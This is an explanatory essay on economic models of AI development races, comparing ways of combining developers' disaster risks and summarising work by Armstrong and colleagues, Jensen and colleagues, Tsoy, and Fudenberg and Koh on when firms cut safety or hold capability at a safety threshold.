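Suppose the probability of disaster over some period is 10% for A, 1% for B and 10% for C, and their chances of winning the race are 60%, 30% and 10%. These figures are also invented.

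In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the industry frontier. A has the most capable system, so the industry's risk is A's 10%. B and C add no risk while they are behind, and ten firms as capable as A would be no more dangerous than A alone.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety. In their main version, each developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster, whoever wins. The chance that none of them does is the product of their chances of staying safe:

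1 − (0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.198, or 19.8%.

In their alternative version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Each developer's risk then counts in proportion to its chance of winning:

(0.6 × 0.10) + (0.3 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.10) = 0.073, or 7.3%.

The winning chances need a separate assumption, because a score of 100 against 92 doesn't determine how often A beats B. Jensen and colleagues set a developer's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance. Applying this formula to the capability levels in the example would give nearly equal chances of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. Chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 require performance in the ratio 6:3:1, which spreads the developers much further apart than the capability levels do.

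Gan averages the accumulated hazards. A 10% chance of disaster corresponds to an accumulated hazard of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and a 1% chance to about 0.010. The average for the three developers is about 0.074, which gives

1 − exp(−0.074) = 0.071, or about 7.1%.

Both 7.3% and 7.1% can be lower than A's own 10% because of what the 10% means in each calculation. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is the chance of disaster *given that A wins*. If hazards are averaged, it is the chance of disaster if *every* lab developed its systems as A does. If A actually had a 10% chance of causing a disaster for everyone, the total risk would be at least 10%, because adding B and C can't make A's system safer.

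The 19.8% depends on the developers' failures being independent. For two rivals that both rush, Carlsmith mentions that a failure of one side's alignment work may not be fully correlated with a failure of the other's. If A, B and C all use the same flawed method and fail in the same circumstances, the chance of at least one disaster could be as low as 10%. If their failures never coincide, it is 21%. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure near the pessimistic end of the range, and the failures of developers that copy each other's safety methods may be far from independent.

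### Which policies the rules favour

The next table applies each rule to some possible changes, with everything else held fixed.

| Change | Industry frontier only | Independent risks | Winner only | Averaged hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19.8% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| A becomes perfectly safe | 0% | 10.9% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| C becomes perfectly safe | 10% | 10.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| A and B swap chances of winning | 10% | 19.8% | 4.6% | 7.1% |
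| B leaves the race | 10% | 19.0% | 10% | 10% |

If only the industry frontier matters, a regulator should concentrate on the leader and can ignore C until it catches up. This approach is reasonable for dangers that appear only at the highest level of capability and depend on precautions common to all developers, but it works poorly for dangers that C's weaker system can already cause.

If the developers' risks are independent, making C safe is worth exactly as much as making A safe. Every additional developer adds some risk, even one as careful as B. This model suits accidents and misuse, where a weaker company's system can do serious harm even if the company wins nothing.

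Under the winner-only rule, safety work lowers the risk most at the likely winner. This is the only one of the four rules under which helping a careful developer win lowers the risk. Giving B the better chance lowers it from 7.3% to 4.6%. If B leaves, the risk rises to 10%, because the winner is then certain to be A or C. The rule fits a race to build the first superintelligence if the winner's system alone determines what happens to everyone.

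Jensen and colleagues found that the choice of rule can change which developer should get cheaper computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is hard than one that thinks it is easy, as long as they disagree strongly enough. This does not always hold when the risks are independent.

If hazards are averaged, the chance of avoiding disaster is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9, the product used when risks are treated as independent. Both methods therefore rank safety improvements in the same order as long as the number of developers stays the same, and differ only in the size of the risk. When a developer enters or leaves, the risk can rise under one method and fall under the other. If B leaves, the risk falls slightly when risks are independent, but rises from 7.1% to 10% when hazards are averaged, because B, the careful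 developer, no longer lowers the average.

Gan averages the labs' hazards so that the number of labs affects the risk only through how competition changes their behaviour. Gan says that this does not estimate how much physical danger a new lab would add, and also tries a version in which each lab's contribution stays fixed when others enter. Suppose six labs each have an accumulated hazard of 0.105. The average gives a 10% chance of disaster, the same as for three such labs. If each lab instead contributes a third of its hazard however many labs there are, the total is 6 × 0.105 / 3 = 0.21, and the chance of disaster is about 19%. If the risks were fully independent, it would be about 47%. A claim that a merger or a new competitor would make AI safer may therefore depend entirely on how the model combines the risks.

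### Does it matter which two quantities are used?

A commenter on *AI for AI safety* suggested tracking the average of capability and safety and the difference between them, arguing that a choice of variables should reflect some pattern in the world. Tracking capability and safety separately would be justified if they were mostly independent, or if most interventions changed only one of them, but the commenter doubted both. The commenter also proposed using the average and difference on a logarithmic scale, or one of the two levels together with the difference. Another complaint was that "raising the safety frontier" is ambiguous when there are many developers, because humanity's survival depends on all of them.

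Carlsmith agreed that the levels are not independent, but he wasn't sure how the proposed alternatives would be better. On the last complaint, he pointed out that his earlier essay does discuss developers with different levels. He had tried more complicated versions and decided that the extra detail wasn't worth it.

In the three-developer example, replacing each developer's capability and safety levels with their average and difference leaves the timings unchanged. A has an average of 97.5 and a difference of 5, B has 94 and −4, and C has 82.5 and 5. Adding half the difference to the average gives capability, and subtracting it gives the safety frontier. When A pauses, its average rises by 0.25 a month and its difference falls by 0.5, so the overshoot still takes ten months to disappear. B still matches A's capability after eight months. Leads are harder to see from the averages, because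 A's average is only 3.5 points above B's although its capability lead is 8.

A logarithmic scale changes the relative size of the overshoots. A and C are past their safety frontiers by the same number of points, but A's capability is 5.3% above its frontier and C's is 6.3% above, so C has the larger overshoot on a logarithmic scale. The scale doesn't change who is ahead or who is past their safety frontier. But a formula that converts overshoot into risk must be adjusted for the new scale, or it will wrongly rate C as more dangerous than A.

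The commenter's worry about independence matters most when the levels are uncertain. Suppose the estimates of B's capability and safety frontier each have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, there is about an 8% chance that B is past its safety frontier. If a flaw in a test pushes both estimates in the same direction, so that the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance is close to zero. Using the average and the difference instead doesn't remove the problem, because the modeller still has to decide how the errors are related.

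Fudenberg and Koh's model starts with two capabilities and a safety threshold, but they solve it using only the overshoot, D, which is the industry frontier's distance above the threshold, and the leader's lead, G. These are enough because, given how they model profits, raising both firms' capabilities and the threshold by the same amount multiplies all profits by the same factor and leaves the risk unchanged, so it doesn't affect what either firm should do. For A and B, D is 5 and G is 8. While A pauses and B races, D falls by 0.5 a month and G by 1, so D reaches zero after ten months and G after eight, as before. Adding C would require a second lead, and separate safety frontiers would require an overshoot for each developer.

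## Why would a developer give up safety for capability?

Safety work takes money, computing power and time that a developer could use to get ahead. In the simplest race models, each developer decides once how much safety to give up, without seeing the others' decisions, and then one of them wins. "Safety" here means how likely a developer's system is to avoid causing a disaster. Developers choose this level themselves, unlike the safety frontier, which is a limit on how capable a safe system can be.

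*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the basic mechanism. One company cuts its spending on safety, security and impact evaluation to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their own spending to regain their places. The equations are mostly about where the cuts stop.

### Racing to the Precipice

Several later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report published in a journal in 2016. In this model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues call c "capability", but it measures how good a team is at building AI, not how capable its current system is.

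Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so full safety lowers the score by one point. The team with the highest score wins. If μ is 10, one point is small compared with the differences in skill. If μ is 0.5, the least skilled team can beat the most skilled by dropping all its precautions, provided the most skilled team keeps all of its own.

The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and its system works, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

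Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. If both choose the same safety level s, each has an even chance of winning. Now one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the expected gain is ε × es/μ. But the cut also makes the team's own system more dangerous, which matters only if the team would have won anyway. That has a probability of one half, so the expected loss is ε/2. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

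es/μ = 1/2, which gives s = μ/(2e).

With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If both were safer than that, each would gain by being less safe than the other, and if both were less safe, each would prefer to be more careful. The chance of disaster is 50%, yet neither team is more likely to win than if both had been perfectly safe. If μ is at least 2e, skill matters enough that neither team cuts safety at all.

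With n teams, cutting safety by ε still raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, but the team now wins only one time in n, so its own low safety harms it less often. The safety level therefore falls to μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

The calculation changes when everyone's skill is public. Only the two best teams then matter. Let the better one lead by Δ (delta) in skill and choose safety s. The other can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. These are equal when

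s = Δ/e,

and this is the most safety the leader can afford. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses 0.5. The second team could win only at a safety level of 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, and it gets the same 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing. With a lead of 0.6 or more, the leader can be perfectly safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in between, where each team knows its own skill but not the others'. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas for some invented values.

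| Maximum skill μ | Enmity e | Teams | Teams know no one's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher μ. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own skill and μ is high. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only unskilled teams give up safety in that case and the most skilled of five is rarely unskilled.

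Surprisingly, the race is safest in the first column, where the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that learn they are equally capable have a reason to cut safety to get ahead of each other. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard.

Enmity is easier to change than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a promise by every firm to donate part of its profits if it wins. Suppose that enmity is 1, the winner donates half, and firms consider a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. A safe win is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 to the winner and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the loser. The gap is 0.5 out of 0.9, so the effective enmity is about 0.56 instead of 1. This would cut the risk in the first row of the table from 50% to 10% when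 no team knows any team's skill, even its own.

The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give up an advantage alone. The winner might still break the promise, and Bova and colleagues concede that a firm with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

In that model the highest score always wins, so for two level teams the smallest cut in safety decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the random skill, the safety choice and the payoffs but add luck. They consider two states, with scores k₁ and k₂, and the first wins with probability

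exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' race.

The effect of luck is easy to calculate for two states that know they are level. A small cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by about mε/4. Winning instead of losing is still worth es and the cut still costs ε/2, so the two states settle on

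s = 2/(me),

or on full safety if this is above 1. With enmity at 0.9, they are perfectly safe up to a decisiveness of about 2.2. At m = 6 their safety level is 0.37, and at m = 50 it is 0.04.

When the states' capabilities are published, therefore, pairs that find out they are far apart compete less, while pairs that find out they are close cut corners. Luck weakens the second effect, because even in a close race cutting safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. For the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the limit of no luck give almost the same risk, about 49%, whether information is public or private.

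The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both find that a race is at least as safe when states don't know even their own skill as when they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also found that public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity are low, as in the third row of the table. The main difference between the papers is their assumption about luck. Revealing capabilities can do harm if the better-placed developer is nearly certain to win and enmity is high. Otherwise, it usually helps.

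No one has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how predictable researchers think progress is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining time fairly well, and it spent heavily to finish sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. This arguably includes AI systems built by scaling up earlier ones, so the more comforting result may not apply to them.

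Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, which it kept hidden, and the United States built quickly because it believed it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, in contrast, showed publicly that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up its own programme. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

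A revealed gap also calms the race only if the weaker side accepts being behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues' main results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions also affect the risk in their model, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness.

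### Dividing computing power between safety and performance

Armstrong and colleagues treat skill as a gift of nature. Jensen and colleagues instead let developers buy it, in the form of computing power, which AI researchers call *compute*. A developer spends X_p units of compute on performance and X_s units on safety, with these results:

p = B X_p^β
s = A X_s^α p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at performance work and safety work. The exponents β (beta) and α (alpha) set how fast performance and safety grow with the compute spent on them. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute doubles the result. The exponent θ (theta) sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s. If θ is negative, better performance makes the system safer.

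In this model, s is the *odds* that a developer avoids causing a disaster. The corresponding probability is s/(1 + s), so odds of 9 mean a 90% chance of avoiding one.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n).

Its expected payoff is

u_i = σq_i − (1 − σ)d_i − r(X_s,i + X_p,i),

where σ (sigma) is the chance that no developer causes a disaster, d_i is what a disaster would cost this developer, and r is the price of a unit of compute. The prize is worth 1. This is the version with independent risks. If only the winner can cause a disaster, σ in the first term becomes the chance that this developer's own system is safe, and in the second it becomes the average weighted by the chances of winning.

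Under this payoff, a developer is tempted to give up safety for performance because compute spent on safety raises σ, which benefits every developer, while compute spent on performance raises its own chance of winning and lowers the others'.

It might seem that expensive compute must be bad for safety, because developers would save on safety first. According to Jensen and colleagues, it depends on θ. Putting the first equation into the second gives

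s = A B^(−θ) X_s^α X_p^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies its compute for both safety and capability by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, this is c^(0.5 − 0.5θ). Suppose a developer with safety odds of 9, or a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, halves all its compute. If θ is 0, its odds fall to 6.4 and its chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 86%. If θ is 1, its odds stay at 9. If θ is 2, its odds rise to 12.7 and its chance rises to 93%, because the drop in capability reduces the risk more than the drop in safety work increases it.

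But a developer may also change how it splits its compute when the price rises. For two identical developers, each buys compute until the last unit is worth its price, which gives

X_s = σ(½ + d)α / [r(1 + s)]
X_p = σβ[¼ − (½ + d)θ/(1 + s)] / r.

In both, the price r appears only in the denominator. Substituting them into the formula for s gives

s = r^(θβ − α) × H(s),

where H(s) stands for everything that doesn't contain the price. With α = β = 0.5 and θ at zero or above, H(s)/s falls as s rises. A higher price therefore raises s if θβ is greater than α and lowers it if θβ is smaller. Dearer compute makes these developers safer only if

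θ > α/β,

which here means θ > 1. Jensen and colleagues give the scaling argument and then check the claim numerically over many values of the constants, as they do for their other results. They don't offer general proofs.

So a tax on compute could make AI safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments by Bai and colleagues in which language models trained to be helpful and ones trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. This hints that α and β may be close, but it gives no estimate of θ.

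### Which developer should get cheap compute?

A government or a cloud company could also charge developers different prices for compute. If one developer gets compute almost free, the chance of disaster falls towards zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can win easily while still investing heavily in safety. A smaller subsidy can raise that chance unless θ is low. The fall towards zero also requires a prize of fixed size. If the favoured developer gains from more performance even without rivals, it may not use its advantage to improve safety.

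When one developer is better at producing performance, which one to subsidise again depends on θ. Suppose each developer's risk is independent. If θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, but subsidising the stronger one widens its lead and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety, so it is better to help the weaker one. If θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and helping the stronger one reduces the pressure on it. Jensen and colleagues plot an example in which one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price. At the highest values of θ in that example, it is safest to subsidise neither. If instead only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one whenever θ is above −1.

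Whether a subsidy should go to the more safety-conscious developer depends on why it is more safety-conscious. It may believe that safety is hard to achieve (that A is low). Helping such a developer is better under the winner-only rule if the two developers disagree strongly enough about A, but if they disagree only a little, it can be safer to help the more optimistic one.

Alternatively, both developers may agree on how hard safety is, but one thinks a disaster would be worse for it (a higher d). Jensen and colleagues find that, for many values of the constants, it is then better to subsidise the *less* concerned developer. If the concerned one gets the money, its rival gives up safety to keep up. If the less concerned one gets it, it faces less pressure, and the concerned one won't give up as much safety to compete. All of this assumes that developers want the prize and care about safety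 only because a disaster would harm them. A developer that cares purely about safety would behave differently.

### Splitting the same resources among more developers

Subsidies add resources to the race, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when more firms share a fixed pool. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. This raises total speed, even though total resources stay the same, and increases the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

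They also find that reaching AGI is worth the risk to the firms only when the number of firms is below a critical level, and that above this level firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. This result goes further than *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which had described a race in which winning ends up barely worth it for the winner.

An invented example shows how a firm could rationally join such a race. Five firms compete for a prize worth 10, and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 20, whoever wins. Even the winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would prefer that no one built AGI. But if the other four race anyway, a firm that stays out still faces the risk of catastrophe and expects −8. If it joins, it has a one-in-five chance of the prize and expects −8 + 0.2 × 6 = −6.8. An account of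 the research by UChicago Harris (2026) suggests that this may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. They may want rules that bind everyone because no company can safely slow down alone.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both safety and capability. A limit on compute could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. In the model, a firm also has a reason to commit publicly to caution, since its rivals should respond by slowing down if they believe it.

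*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model that nearly reverses the claim that more competitors mean more danger. Each player chooses how powerful and unrestricted to make its technology, and crossing an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the most reckless player's choice affects whether the threshold is crossed. A player that is more careful than the rest gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all players are equally reckless.

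How reckless they are depends on the player that most wants to win. Let π be the value it places on winning, where a catastrophe would cost it 1 compared with losing safely. With N players, the pull towards recklessness is

α(N − 1)π / [N(N + π)].

Here α measures how strongly extra power improves the chance of winning, and is unrelated to the α in the compute model. For an equilibrium short of total recklessness, the danger from going slightly further must be at least as strong as the pull of a better chance of winning. With α = 1 and π = 0.5, this pull is 0.10 for two players, 0.07 for five and 0.04 for ten. Two rivals are the worst case as long as π is below 1. But if the keenest player values winning at ten times what it would lose in a catastrophe (π = 10), the pull rises from 0.42 with two players to 0.53 with five.

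Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models treat the extra risk differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a careless team endangers the world only if it wins, which happens less often when there are more teams, whereas in Polborn's model the most reckless player endangers everyone whether or not it wins. Adding players to Polborn's model therefore leaves the danger from taking more risk largely unchanged, while making any one player's extra power less likely to decide the contest.

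### When customers pay for safety

Safety can also help a developer win when it is part of what the developer sells. Jensen and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example, because few people would buy one that drives well but often crashes. In such a market θ is low or even negative. If θ is −0.5 and α and β are still 0.5, doubling all compute multiplies the safety odds by about 1.7.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms use it in their products. For example, travel agencies might use it for a customer-service chatbot, which could give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training.

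A firm keeps adding safety data until the next batch costs as much as the accidents it prevents. In the case where doubling the data halves the accident costs, its target is proportional to

√(cost of accidents × sensitivity of profit to costs ÷ price of data).

If accidents become four times as expensive, the firm doubles its safety data. Anything the provider has already done counts towards the target, so the firm does less when the provider does more, but this never reduces the total.

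In this model, competition pushes firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. With five firms that sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each aims for about 1.9 times the safety level that would be best for the industry. But competition also reduces profits, so five firms aim for about 20% less safety than two firms would in the same market.

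The provider's safety work benefits every firm that uses its AI model, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains over fees. It may therefore invest too little, even though its customers would collectively be willing to pay for more. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more in safety if it charges a subscription instead of a fee for each unit of text. In Tsoy's economic model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers this investment, though a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI at all.

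Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the product less useful, so the trade-off in the race models doesn't arise. The rewards for safety also depend on who an accident harms. A travel agency whose chatbot misleads customers suffers more than a rival whose chatbot doesn't. In the race models, a disaster ruins the careful developers along with the careless one, and being safer than a rival brings no commercial advantage. A company could therefore respond to its customers by working hard to reduce rude or unreliable answers while neglecting the dangers that would affect everyone.

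Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage from being first can lead firms to release AI too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also have a commercial reason to wait, because it can learn from what goes wrong when a rival releases its system. If this is worth more than being first, firms try to outwait each other instead of racing to release, and too few enter.

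## When would rivals hold their capability at the safety threshold?

In most of the race models so far, each developer decides once how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other, so a firm that slows down can hope its rival will slow down too. They ask when firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government making them.

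### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability A rises at that speed. The shared safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. A firm that is *racing* goes at speed 1, so its capability rises faster than the threshold. A firm that is *pacing* stays on the threshold by going at speed g. As before, there is a hazard only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

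Firm i, whose rival is firm j, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains 0.1 of capability while its rival's capability stays the same earns about 22% more. If both gain 0.1, both earn about 11% more.

In the model, firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would permanently end for both. Development costs nothing, so the risk of disaster is their only reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

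Firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β, because otherwise the total profits of two racing firms could be infinite. The examples below use the illustrative values r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, with a hazard λ (lambda) that is the same at every height above the threshold. With r = 3, a profit one time unit from now is worth 5% of the same profit today, so for any ordinary firm, a time unit is much longer than a year.

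### The two cutoffs

Suppose both firms start level on the threshold, each earning profit at a rate of 1. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 and there is no risk. Each firm's discounted profits add up to

1 / [r − g(α − β)] = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

If both race, profits grow twice as fast, at α − β = 1, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard reduces expected profits in the same way as a higher discount rate, so each firm gets

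1 / [r − (α − β) + λ] = 1 / (2 + λ).

Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

which is 0.5 in the example. The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits that the firms get by racing. If the hazard is lower than this, pacing can't last. Either firm can race forever and get at least 1/(2 + λ) whatever its rival does, because the rival can never go faster than speed 1.

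The other cutoff comes from asking whether a leader would slow down if its follower raced no matter what. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and so far ahead that the follower won't catch up for a very long time. If the leader paces, its profits grow at gα − β and it gets

1 / (r + β − gα) = 1 / (3 + 1 − 1) = 1/3.

If it races, it gets 1/(2 + λ) as before. Racing is at least as good when

λ ≤ (1 − g)α,

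which is 1 in the example. Here β drops out, because the follower's progress costs the leader the same whether the leader races or paces.

The cutoff is the same for a smaller lead, since the leader can pace for a while and start racing before the follower catches up. Pacing for half a time unit before racing raises the leader's payoff from 0.3125 to 0.329 at a hazard of 1.2, but lowers it from 0.370 to 0.342 at a hazard of 0.7.

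| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, follower races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.4 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.4 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.4 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

These results use a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, a demanding kind of Nash equilibrium. Each firm's strategy sets a speed for every possible position of the two firms and the threshold, and must be the firm's best choice in all of them.

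At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would be 8% better off pacing than racing. But a firm can't get this gain by pacing alone. If it paces from a level start while its rival races, it gets 1/(3 + 0.7) = 0.27, because it falls behind and the rival's system is just as dangerous as before. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The last row's name, "Pacing only", is slightly misleading. At a hazard of 1.2, racing from *every* position is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would slow down. But a firm exactly level with a rival that is committed to racing still does better by racing (0.3125) than by pacing (0.24).

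When the hazard grows with the overshoot, there is no single λ to compare with the cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. If racing is worth R, then

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

For example, if the hazard is about 6.4 per unit of overshoot, two racing firms face no hazard at first, 0.32 after 0.1 time units and 3.2 after one. Racing is then worth 0.345, so the effective hazard is 1/0.345 − 2, or about 0.9. This is between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are equilibria.

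### Why a leader waits for its follower

The pacing strategy must also specify what firms do when one is ahead. The firm behind always races, which raises its profit and adds no danger, since the hazard depends only on the leader. The leader then chooses its best response, knowing that it will lose its lead if it stays at the threshold.

A leader may pace, holding its capability at the safety threshold, even though this lets the follower catch up, if it expects both firms to pace afterwards. Suppose the hazard is 0.7 and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.05, which the follower can close in a tenth of a time unit. The leader gets 0.370 if it races forever. If it paces until the follower catches up, it gets 0.383 if both firms then pace, but only 0.361 if both then race. Pacing is therefore better for the leader only if it expects the follower to hold at the threshold too.

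A leader with a lead of G that waits and then paces with its rival gets

1/3 + (0.4 − 1/3) × exp(−6G).

This is less than 0.370 once the lead G exceeds about 0.098. A leader further ahead than that races forever, because if it waited, it would give up more of its lead and joint pacing would take longer to begin. The follower can't help by slowing down, since that would only lengthen the leader's wait. At a hazard of 1.2, the leader waits however far ahead it is.

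If the hazard grows the further capability exceeds the safety threshold, a leader slightly above the threshold may race a little further before pausing. This adds risk but keeps it in front for longer, because the follower has further to go to catch up.

### Faster safety progress

Both cutoffs fall as g rises. When the threshold moves quickly, a pacing firm can grow almost as fast as a racing one, so it gives up little by staying safe. With a hazard of 0.4, only racing is possible in the example at g = 0.5, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At g = 0.7 the cutoffs are 0.3 and 0.6, and pacing also becomes possible. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing is possible.

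But racing can remain an equilibrium even with faster progress. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the overshoot. The closer g is to 1, the more slowly a racing firm pulls away from the threshold, so both the danger and the advantage of racing shrink. With the example's other values, racing stays an equilibrium at every g below 1 if the hazard is no more than 4 per unit of overshoot. If the hazard is less than 2 per unit, pacing never becomes an equilibrium.

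Patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows with the overshoot, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race. With a constant hazard, patience makes no difference, and r does not appear in either cutoff.

### Firms that are already far above the threshold

Even firms that would pace from a level start on the threshold may refuse to come back to it. Since they can't withdraw their systems, coming back means pausing, with no growth and with the hazard still running. For two level firms with an overshoot of D and a hazard of 0.7, pausing and then pacing is worth

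1/3.7 + (0.4 − 1/3.7) × exp(−7.4D).

Continuing to race is worth 0.370 at any height because the hazard is constant. Pausing is better only if D is below about 0.035, or about 0.093 at a hazard of 1.2. If D is above the limit, the firms race forever, although they would have paced if they had stopped in time.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a limit exists for every hazard function they allow. Their proof relies on the hazard function being concave. If the hazard instead rose more and more steeply, firms far above the threshold would have a stronger reason to stop.

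### Agreements that depend on past behaviour

The strategies above depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on what the firms did earlier, such as a *grim trigger*, in which both firms pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers it to joint racing. This condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so using past behaviour does not make pacing possible at any lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove the result for many other profit functions too.

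If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only possible outcome when they start level at the safety threshold, even if their strategies can depend on past play. In the example with a hazard of 0.4, this is guaranteed only if the discount rate r is above 4.6.

For some other values, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. A disaster would ruin both firms, so a firm that pauses can rely on its rival to return to the threshold out of self-interest. The rival's return also protects the firm that paused. Any equilibrium must give each firm at least what it could get by pausing, which rules out the most dangerous paths.

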